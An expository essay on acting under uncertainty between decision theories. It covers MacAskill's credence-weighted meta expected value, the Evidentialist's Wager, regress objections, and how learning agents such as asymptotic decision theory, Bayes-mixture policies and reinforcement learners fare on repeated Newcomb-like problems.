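None of these standards has settled the dispute between CDT and EDT, so an agent may have to choose while unsure which theory is correct. The philosopher William MacAskill has a proposal for her. He outlined it on LessWrong as wdmacaskill (2013), in *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, and developed it in his thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). He calls it meta decision theory, the phrase Dai later used for the combined theory. In this credence-weighted theory, the agent multiplies the value each theory gives an act by her credence in that theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be correct:

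MEV(act) = P(EDT) × EEV(act) + P(CDT) × CEV(act)

EEV and CEV are the act's expected values as calculated by EDT and CDT, respectively. P(EDT) and P(CDT) are the agent's credences in the two theories. She picks the act with the highest total, which MacAskill calls the act's meta expected value.

Suppose an agent has 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT, and faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more by EDT's calculation, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more by CDT's. Weighted by her credences, these differences become $97,900 for one-boxing and $900 for two-boxing. She therefore takes one box, although she thinks CDT is probably right.

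If box A holds $a, one-boxing is ahead by 980,000 − a according to EDT, and two-boxing is ahead by a according to CDT. The weighted lead of one-boxing is 0.1 × (980,000 − a) − 0.9 × a = 98,000 − a, so she switches to two-boxing when box A holds more than $98,000.

| Money in box A | EDT's lead for one-boxing | CDT's lead for two-boxing | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $980,000 | $0 | One box, by $98,000 |
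| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | One box, by $97,000 |
| $98,000 | $882,000 | $98,000 | Tie |
| $200,000 | $780,000 | $200,000 | Both boxes, by $102,000 |
| $980,000 | $0 | $980,000 | Both boxes, by $882,000 |

In general, she switches to taking both boxes when the money in box A exceeds $980,000 times her credence in EDT. With the usual $1,000 in box A, a credence in EDT of just over 0.1% is enough to make her take one box.

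### Reasons to hedge

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) uses the cases in the top and bottom rows to argue for hedging between the two theories. When box A is empty, CDT ranks the two acts equally and EDT strongly favours one-boxing, so it seems that even someone with 90% credence in CDT should take one box. When box A holds $980,000, EDT ranks the acts equally and CDT favours two-boxing, so even someone with 90% credence in EDT should take both. Neither theory by itself recommends one-boxing in the first case and two-boxing in the second.

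MacAskill argues that people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem change with the stakes. Suppose the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a cure for a million children if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Taking both boxes for the gum seems clearly wrong. Now suppose the transparent box instead holds a second cure for a million children, and the opaque box holds the first cure and the gum if the predictor forecast one-boxing. Leaving the transparent box behind now seems clearly wrong, though EDT still recommends it if the predictor never errs.

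Yudkowsky, commenting on the 2013 post, offered a simpler explanation of the second case. He suggested that people can't really imagine being certain that the predictor is perfect, and that a slight doubt is enough to make two-boxing the better choice even for a TDT agent. MacAskill answers this kind of objection in his thesis, saying he would judge both cases the same way if ten thousand children's lives replaced the gum. That weakens Yudkowsky's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because with those stakes EDT itself recommends two-boxing in the second case if the predictor errs more than about 0.5% of the time.

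MacAskill also applies the idea to cases with less extreme stakes. Most people agree with CDT that the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke. But they agree with EDT that a man shouldn't press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is almost sure that he isn't one, but only a psychopath would press it, so pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to die. MacAskill estimates that the stakes are about 10 times as high for EDT as for CDT in the smoking case, 99 times as high in Newcomb's problem, and higher still with the button. Intuitions favour EDT more strongly in the same order. The estimates rest on MacAskill's own sense of which risks people would accept, but MacAskill and colleagues report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

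### How this differs from a combined theory

A combined theory chooses which component to use based on the kind of problem. Every row of the table describes the same kind of problem, so a combined theory would normally use the same component in every row. The credence-weighted agent instead switches partway down the table, and the amount at which it switches depends on its credences.

She may even choose an act that both theories reject. MacAskill imagines someone playing the two games with the gum at the same time. In each game, EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. The credence-weighted agent takes one box in the first game and both in the second. By either theory's calculation, she gives up only a stick of gum, while following the wrong theory in both games would lose a million lives.

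An agent can reasonably choose an act that she knows isn't the best. MacAskill compares her to a doctor whose patient has one of two equally likely conditions. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills a patient with the second, and another drug does the reverse. A third drug almost completely cures either condition. The doctor should give the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would work better.

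Agents who follow the credence-weighted theory therefore don't aim for the best payoff on every problem, and they often get less. When box A holds $200,000, the agent with 90% credence in CDT takes both boxes and can expect $210,000, while an EDT agent can expect $990,000.

The same agent also does worse than a CDT agent when she receives the letter about termites. According to EDT, paying $1,000 is better by $999,000, because refusing would be a sure sign of an infestation. According to CDT, refusing is better by $1,000. Weighted by her credences, these amounts are $99,900 for paying and $900 for refusing, so she pays. She would pay even if her credence in EDT were only 0.2%. A combined theory could use EDT for Newcomb's problem and CDT for the letter, and so do as well on each as the better of the two theories.

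An unfair problem can also single out a credence-weighted agent. An examiner might pay $10 to anyone who is certain of one decision theory and nothing to anyone who has doubts. Or a predictor could use the agent's procedure and credences to set up the ten-box problem, putting the prize in the box she is least likely to choose. These losses don't show that hedging was unreasonable, just as a patient's incomplete cure doesn't show that the doctor chose badly.

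Yudkowsky asked under the 2013 post whether the proposal does anything that UDT doesn't. wdmacaskill replied that UDT is a theory for choosing acts, whereas his proposal extends such theories to cover doubt about which of them is correct. He also thought the two recommend different things, because UDT always takes one box and gives what most decision theorists consider the wrong answer about smoking. Yudkowsky answered that UDT is supposed to recommend smoking, and that this is much of the point of theories like TDT and UDT.

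UDT gets better payoffs than the credence-weighted theory on these examples. A UDT agent takes one box when box A holds $200,000 and refuses to pay the letter-writer. But she may not be certain that UDT is correct, and MacAskill's proposal is meant for people with such doubts. Hedging could then cost her money. For example, if she had 99% credence in UDT and 1% in EDT and followed the weighted calculation, she would pay the letter-writer.

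Yudkowsky was also worried about Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price. If one of the theories being weighed implies that the agent should pay, the enormous stakes under that theory could decide her choice, however little credence she gives it. wdmacaskill accepted that this is a general problem for acting when unsure which decision theory is right. He suggested that anyone who would limit how much huge rewards count within a decision theory should also limit how much they count when weighing theories.

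### Putting the theories on one scale

The formula adds EDT's values to CDT's, which makes sense only if both use the same units. If CDT's values counted ten times as much as EDT's, the agent with 90% credence in CDT would switch to two-boxing once box A held about $10,800, rather than $98,000.

This is a serious problem for people who are unsure about morality. Someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five may be torn between a theory that counts lives and one that forbids killing. Neither theory provides a way to compare the badness of four extra deaths with the badness of breaking the rule against killing.

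MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is much easier for EDT and CDT, because both multiply the values of outcomes by probabilities and add up the products. The two theories differ only in which probabilities they use, so an outcome such as a life saved has the same value in both calculations.

This answer doesn't work for every rule an agent might find plausible. The rule of picking the alphabetically first option, for example, ranks acts but doesn't specify how much better one is than another, so the formula has no number to multiply. A combined theory can include such a rule because it only needs each component to return an act.

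### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that if hedging is rational, altruists should generally follow EDT even when they think CDT is much more likely to be right. Its main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B.

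Under EDT, one-boxing saves 9.9 lives on average and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing always saves one more life than one-boxing. An agent with only 1% credence in EDT would take both boxes, because the difference under EDT would have to be more than 99 times the difference under CDT for her to take only one, and it is 8.8 times as large.

But the universe probably contains many other agents who reason much as she does and face similar problems. Her taking one box is evidence that they do the same and save more lives. If she cares about those lives, EDT counts them. CDT doesn't, because her choice has no effect on what the others do. Her decision changes once the other agents make the stakes under EDT 11.25 times as large. If her one-boxing makes each of them one percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 agents are enough. MacAskill and colleagues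 cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10 million billion future lives, though they accept that people can reasonably disagree about how many similar agents to expect.

One objection is that using the same values for both theories unfairly favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues reply that other agents can also lower EDT's stakes. In their example, box A holds $10,000 for a good charity and box B may hold $20,000. The agent has an evil twin who faces the same choice with half as much money, always chooses as she does, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. EDT's stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while CDT's remain $10,000. But they think such cases are rare, because an agent whose choice is evidence about one other person's choice will usually have evidence about many other people's choices too.

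The argument is harder to make if the universe is infinite, since infinitely many lives may be saved whichever choice the agent makes. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the expected results in ever larger regions around her. That makes one-boxing better, but the method conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

MacAskill and colleagues say the argument works equally well for FDT, which also takes account of agents who reason alike. The argument applies mainly to altruists, because someone who cares only about her own dose gains nothing from learning that distant strangers got theirs.

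### Doubts about the weighting rule

An agent who is unsure between CDT and EDT may also be unsure whether to weight them by her credences or follow the one she thinks is more likely to be right. To weigh these two rules against each other, she needs a third rule, which she can also doubt, and so on without end.

MacAskill shows that even the weighting formula comes in two versions. The causal version uses the agent's current credences, and the evidential version uses the credences she would have after learning what she chose. These credences can differ if her choice is evidence about which theory is correct. In his example, Sophie thinks she is typical, and that what typical people do in Newcomb's problem is good evidence about which theory is right. The transparent box will save one million lives, and the opaque box will save two million if it isn't empty. She is almost certain the opaque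 box is full, but if she took both boxes, she would be almost certain it was empty.

One-boxing is worth about 2 million lives under both EDT and CDT. Two-boxing is worth about 1 million under EDT and about 3 million under CDT. Sophie starts with 51% credence in EDT, which would rise to 52% if she took one box and fall to 40% if she took both.

- By the causal version, two-boxing is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million lives. One-boxing is worth 2 million, so she takes one box.
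- By the evidential version, two-boxing is worth 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2 million lives, so she takes both.

If Sophie uses the evidential version, she can foresee that she will save fewer lives. MacAskill therefore prefers the causal version, but he doesn't think anyone should be certain of it.

He gives two replies to the regress. First, he argues that the objection would also count against ordinary decision theory, because allowing for doubts about the weather but not about decision theories is just as arbitrary as allowing for doubts about decision theories but not about weighting rules. Second, he argues that an agent can stop once all the rules she finds plausible recommend the same act, as the causal and evidential versions nearly always do. He also constructs a case in which the recommendation alternates between two acts at every higher level, and accepts that there may then be no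 fact about which act is more rational.

In some cases the disagreement shrinks at each level. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two rules at every level. One rule averages the values that the level below assigns to an act, and the other takes the midpoint between that average and the highest value. If the first level gives the act values of 40 and 60, the next gives 50 and 55, and the one after gives 52.5 and 53.75. The values approach 53⅓, so the agent can settle on a value without deciding which rule is right.

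This works because both rules compromise. If she instead gives 99% credence to averaging and 1% to always using the lowest value, the average falls slightly at each level and eventually approaches the lowest value, so the rule she almost entirely rejects determines her choice.

In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, Sepielli separates the question of how people manage to act from whether they are reckless. People can act because they need a rule only for doubts they are conscious of, and these soon run out. But losing a doubt doesn't make an act safer. A doctor who is unsure about a child's medicine is no less reckless if coffee makes her feel confident before she prescribes it. Sepielli concludes that higher-order rules postpone recklessness without removing it. They are still worth using, because someone who considers several plausible rules and then follows only one gives no weight to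 the others. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress of higher-order rules a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

The combined theory's classification step doesn't start this regress. It depends on features of the problem, not on doubts about which theory is correct, so a fixed classification rule can return an act without a higher rule. An agent who can't tell whether she faces ASP or an ordinary Newcomb problem is unsure about the facts of her situation. The theory can treat "probably ASP, possibly ordinary" as another kind of problem with its own component.

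The regress can return when someone decides which component of a combined theory to use for each kind of problem. A person who is unsure whether CDT or FDT gives the correct answer to Newcomb's problem will be just as unsure which of them her combined theory should use for it. But if she only wants the component whose followers earn more, she can calculate which one that is or look for evidence.

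## Learning from experience which procedure works

An agent who meets the same kind of problem many times can try each component, record the payoffs, and find out which one earns more. If this works, she doesn't need to classify the problem beforehand, because she can choose the right component from its past payoffs.

Repetition can also make a problem fairer. The participant in the 2019 discussion who counted repeated ASP as fair imagined a long sequence of rounds, with the agent and the predictor both knowing the full history. The predictor is a logical inductor, which improves its forecasts by noticing patterns. If the agent keeps taking only box B, the predictor eventually predicts this, even if it can't follow the calculation behind the choice. In the long run, the payoff depends on the agent's policy and not on the agent's source code.

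Suppose the predictor fills box B for a simple one-boxer from the start, but needs 20 rounds before she expects one-boxing from an agent whose calculation is too long to follow. That agent loses $20,000,000 in total, however many rounds follow. The agent averages $980,000 a round over 1,000 rounds and $999,980 over a million. The average difference between the two one-boxers, which made a single round of ASP unfair, almost disappears.

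*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that most theories of rational choice assume an agent facing a decision can perform all the relevant computations. These theories therefore don't allow for this kind of learning.

Even when repetition makes the problem fair, a learner can do badly on it. The predictor in the earlier example puts $10,000 in box B for each percentage point of probability that the agent will take one box. If the agent takes both boxes in 99% of rounds and experiments with one-boxing in the rest, and the predictor can't foresee which rounds those are, box B holds $10,000 every time. One-boxing therefore earns $10,000 and two-boxing earns $11,000.

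If the agent instead takes one box in 99% of rounds and experiments with two-boxing in the other 1%, box B holds $990,000 in every round, and two-boxing again earns $1,000 more. Two-boxing does better in her experiments however she starts, so she takes both boxes more and more often and ends up with little more than $1,000 a round.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, which Jessica Taylor helped to develop in 2016 and Diffractor wrote up in a revised form in 2018, avoids this mistake. Its agent doesn't compare what the two acts have earned. She uses hypotheses called embedders, each of which takes a whole strategy as input and returns the payoff that strategy would get. She then chooses in three steps:

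1. She drops any embedder whose payoff for her own way of choosing doesn't match what she actually gets.
2. Among the rest, she picks the embedder that promises the most from its best strategy.
3. She copies that strategy.

In repeated ASP, an accurate embedder returns $1,000,000 for "always take one box", because the predictor would expect an agent with that strategy to one-box. It returns $1,000 for "always take both", so the agent adopts the one-boxing strategy. According to the post *where does adt go wrong*, the agent gets ASP right because it expects to receive what other agents receive if it switches to their strategies.

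That expectation is reasonable only in problems that treat agents alike. In the original theory, a problem is fair if agents' payoffs converge whenever their choice probabilities do. The version of ASP with a proportionally filled box meets this condition, but the alphabetical examiner doesn't, because she gives two agents different payoffs even if both always pick X.

The condition also excludes a predictor who fills box B only if the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%. Two agents' probabilities of one-boxing can approach 95% from opposite sides, yet one agent will always find the box full and the other will always find it empty. The original optimality claim also required each strategy to settle down in the long run, which ruled out even the game of predicting a changing sequence of zeros and ones.

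The proof of optimality also contained a mistake. Suppose an agent wins $1 if she and another player pick the same side, and the other player picks each side with the same probability as she does. "Always left" and "always right" both earn $1. The original rule divides its choices between equally good strategies, so the agent picks each side half the time and averages 50 cents.

The theory has more trouble with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Going straight is worth 1 if the other driver swerves, swerving is worth 0.8, and a crash is worth 0. An agent considering "always go straight" may use an embedder in which the other driver sees this strategy and learns to swerve. If the other driver follows the same theory, she reasons the same way, and they crash.

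Diffractor replied that repeated crashes would contradict this embedder, so the agent would drop it. But *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how the agent can still do badly by switching unpredictably between two embedders that both match its results. By one calculation, the agent averages about 0.73, when the better embedder would have given 0.81.

The same post adds another test, which an embedder passes if its payoff for an act matches the payoff the agent expects given that she takes that act. With this test, the amount per round by which she falls behind an agent who always used the true embedder keeps shrinking. The result assumes that the true embedder is on her list and passes both tests, and that she learns its payoffs accurately on average.

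The list also has to be finite. Picking the most promising embedder from an endless list can be disastrous. Suppose a button gives the agent an electric shock whenever she presses it. One embedder predicts rewards after the first shock, another after the second, and so on. However many shocks she has had, some embedder still predicts a reward for the next press, so she keeps pressing.

### Learning which environment is the true one

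A more general result doesn't depend on embedders. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter asked when an agent who doesn't know her environment can learn to do as well as one who does. An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on everything the agent has done and seen so far.

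The agent has a list of possible environments, which may be infinite and includes the true one. She assigns each environment an initial probability and follows the mixture policy, which has the highest average reward weighted by those probabilities. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a list if its average reward per round approaches the best possible in every environment on the list. He proves that if any policy is self-optimizing for a list, the mixture policy is too.

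Suppose, for example, that a rival policy experiments for ten rounds at a cost of up to $10 a round, and then plays perfectly. In each environment, it falls short of the best possible total by at most $100, so its weighted average shortfall is also at most $100. The mixture policy has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall can't be larger than the rival's.

If the true environment has a weight of 0.5, the mixture policy's shortfall there is at most $200. A larger shortfall would push the weighted average shortfall above $100, since no policy can offset it by beating the best possible total in another environment. If the weight is 0.01, the limit is $10,000. The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so over a million rounds even $10,000 comes to a cent a round.

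In Dai's argument, the agent has to recognise her problem before she chooses a component, while under Hutter's condition she can find out as she goes along. However, Hutter's environments respond only to the record of what the agent has done and seen. They include a predictor who forecasts from that record, but not an examiner who reads source code, because the examiner can reward two agents differently even when their records are identical.

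Someone could try to build an evil environment that works out which act the mixture policy takes next and pays $10 for any other act. Like the evil problems in provability logic, this environment is fair, but it can't be on a list to which Hutter's theorem applies. If it were, the mixture policy would eventually earn close to $10 a round, but by construction it earns nothing.

The theorem therefore doesn't help when the environment is too complicated for the agent's list. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this case. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a way to succeed when the environment can simulate the agent's future choices and reward or punish the agent for them now. In AXRP's episode 14 (2022), Kosoy explains that it draws on imprecise probability, in which an agent can use a set of probability distributions instead of one. A hypothesis can then describe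 part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified.

In repeated ASP, for example, such a learner could use the partial hypothesis that box B will be full if she takes only that box and runs no program too long for the predictor to follow. Acting on this hypothesis guarantees her $1,000,000 a round. If she chooses the hypothesis with the best guarantee, she takes one box and keeps her calculations short. To learn this, she has to consider that running a program may affect her payoff even if she ignores the result.

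### Traps

No learner can meet Hutter's condition if an early mistake is permanent and nothing warns her of it. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors on her first day. In environment L, the left door pays $10 a day forever and the right door pays nothing. In environment R, the payoffs are swapped.

| First act | Average per day in L | Average per day in R |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | $10 | $0 |
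| Right door | $0 | $10 |
| Toss a coin | $5 | $5 |

Each environment has an optimal policy, but no policy approaches $10 a day in both. If the agent gives L a weight of 0.6 and follows the mixture policy, she takes the left door, with an expected reward of $6 a day. If she is in R, she discovers her mistake that evening and can do nothing about it.

Hutter also proves that the mixture policy is Pareto-optimal for any list, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The guarantee is weak here, because all three policies in the table are Pareto-optimal.

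A combined theory can do better than a learner in this case. If a notice beside the doors identifies the environment, an agent who reads it first gets $10 a day in both environments. Learning by trial works only where the agent can recover from the trials. The lists Hutter gives as examples of meeting his condition consist of ergodic Markov decision processes, which are roughly environments where what happens next depends only on the current situation and act, and where the agent can keep returning to every situation.

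### Giving each strategy enough time

Even without traps, a learner who switches too quickly can misjudge the strategies she is testing. Suppose a predictor fills box B if the learner took only that box in the previous round. The learner alternates between blocks of one-boxing and blocks of two-boxing and compares their average payoffs.

| Rounds in each block | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
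|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 3 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 100 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With blocks of one round, every one-boxing round follows a two-boxing round, so the agent finds box B empty. Every two-boxing round follows a one-boxing round, so the agent gets the million. Each strategy's payoff therefore depends on the other's behaviour. One-boxing earns more only when the blocks are at least three rounds long.

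Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo designed a learning method for environments that react in this way. According to *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, the method chooses among a finite number of strategies, called experts, and performs optimally in the long run, though with no stated speed of learning. The paper extends the method to an infinite list of experts that includes every computer program. The learner lets the selected program make the decisions for longer and longer periods.

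In that paper, the basic bound on the learner's disadvantage is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. Halving an improved version takes a little more than eight times as many. The guarantee covers any computable strategy, so a combined theory with enough time could use the method without information about how its components work.

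Comparing strategies can still fail to reveal a trap. In an example from *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, a learner chooses between two experts, and neither expert loses anything as long as she keeps playing that expert's initial action. But after the actions 0, 0, 1, both experts lose 1 in every later round. Since the learner and the experts all do badly from then on, her record looks no worse than theirs.

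Regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, has a similar weakness. It is the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned by repeating the same act every time, with the opponent's moves held fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this measure is inadequate when the opponent adapts. They define policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the other acts.

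An agent who always takes both boxes earns $100,000 over 100 rounds with the predictor who copies the previous round, if box B starts empty. She has no ordinary regret, because box B was empty every round and taking it alone would have earned her nothing. But if she had taken only box B throughout, the predictor would have filled it from the second round on. She would then have earned $99,000,000, so her policy regret is $98,900,000.

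An agent who always takes one box has no policy regret, but her ordinary regret is $100,000 because she leaves $1,000 behind in each round. Ordinary regret holds the contents of box B fixed, just as a CDT agent does when she compares her two options in a single round. In the repeated game, even a CDT agent should care about policy regret, because her choice in one round causes what she finds in the next.

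Arora and colleagues study learners who see only the payoff of the act they took. They prove that no such learner can guarantee that her policy regret per round will shrink towards zero against an opponent with unlimited memory. A likely reason, as in the example of the two doors, is that an opponent who never forgets can make every later payoff depend on the first act.

Arora and colleagues showed how to convert any method that controls ordinary regret into one that controls policy regret, provided the opponent's memory is limited. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) explains that the conversion groups rounds into batches longer than the opponent's memory. This slows learning somewhat, but the regret per round still shrinks.

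An agent can sometimes recover from her past choices even when her opponent has a long memory. Suppose the predictor fills box B whenever the agent has taken one box in more than half of all rounds so far. After 1,000 rounds of two-boxing, she needs 1,001 rounds of one-boxing to change the forecast. Those rounds cost her $1,001,000, which two full boxes more than repay. But if she tries one-boxing for only 100 rounds, she sees only a loss.

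### What common learning methods do in Newcomb's problem

Many learning programs estimate the reward from each act rather than from a whole strategy. They usually take the act with the highest estimate and sometimes try another. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such programs behave when rewards depend on how likely the program is to choose each act, as well as on the act it chooses.

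One everyday example is a self-driving car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same, and careful driving looks clearly better. But if the car always drives carefully and people know it, they cut in front of it, and journeys take much longer than the experiment suggested.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A is worth 5 and a full box B is worth 10. The probability that box B is full equals the probability that the program takes only box B.

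| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Program's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more in every row, but the overall average falls as the program does it more often. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the program follows it, every act the program might choose is a best act. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here, and it earns half as much as always taking one.

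Bell and colleagues prove that if a program's policy settles, it settles on a ratifiable one. This assumes that the program ends up choosing only acts with the highest estimated payoffs, and that those estimates become accurate. The estimates normally become accurate if the program keeps trying both acts. If it stops trying two-boxing, its estimates may never reflect that two-boxing earns more, and it can go on taking one box.

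The result also requires that the predictor cannot foresee individual experiments. If she predicts every act, including the experimental ones, with a fixed accuracy, box B will usually be full when the program tries one-boxing and empty when it tries two-boxing. An ordinary learner can then discover that one-boxing earns more.

Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a person chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts she will choose. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A program that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't converge to this policy, because it never gives the two acts equal probability.

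Programs that become decisive more gradually can do better. In a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues' simulated programs reliably found that policy if they changed slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts where such a program moves away from the only ratifiable policy and never settles.

Agents that learn the value of whole policies avoid drifting towards two-boxing. According to earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues, such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected value among those they consider. An agent who wants to learn which component of a combined theory to use should therefore compare what she earns while following each one consistently. If she compares single acts, her experiments will mislead her whenever the predictor can't foresee them.

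### What repetition can't fix

If an agent takes one box only to influence later predictions, she has no reason to do so in the last round. A predictor who foresees this leaves the box empty in that round, whatever happened before. The agent then has nothing to gain from one-boxing in the round before last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. If the predictor only looks at the previous round, this argument doesn't apply, and the agent takes one box until the last round, then takes both and gains an extra $1,000.

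An agent who faces ASP only once might still learn by practising on small made-up versions of the problem during the first part of her thinking time. She could notice that deciding early gets better results. But if the practice takes longer than the predictor can follow, she learns this too late. Practice also can't always show her which door to choose, because made-up versions of L and R reward opposite doors and don't reveal which environment is real.

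An agent also can't learn from experience about benefits that go only to other versions of herself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, asks her for $100 if it lands tails, and pays her $10,000 if it lands heads and she would have paid on tails. With a new toss each round, she can learn that being willing to pay earns $4,950 a round on average. But if a single toss settles every round and it lands tails, paying costs her $100 each time, and she learns to refuse.

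*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes these gains from those the agent herself receives when she chooses as her earlier self would have wanted. It places asymptotic decision theory among the theories that can secure gains for the agent herself but don't accept losses to benefit other possible selves.

Other rewards depend on the agent's program in ways she can't affect by choosing differently. In episode *49* of AXRP (2026), the host Daniel Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's code. Many entries cooperated if the other program's code contained a particular string of text and defected otherwise. A program that can rewrite itself might learn to include the string, but one that can only change how it plays could lose thousands of games without improving.

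An examiner could pay $10 a round only to programs that keep no record of past rounds. A program that learned this rule from its record would already be ineligible for the money, because it keeps a record.

Learners can face evil problems too. Suppose a predictor simulates one particular learner and puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes the learner won't take. One box is pretty and worth $10 in itself. After each round, the learner works out what each box would have paid and favours the one with the better record.

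The learner ends up taking the pretty box 50.5% of the time, because at that rate the two boxes have equally good records. Always taking the same box, pretty or plain, would average $505 a round. The learner can work this out from its records, but it never finds the $1,000 and averages only $5.05.
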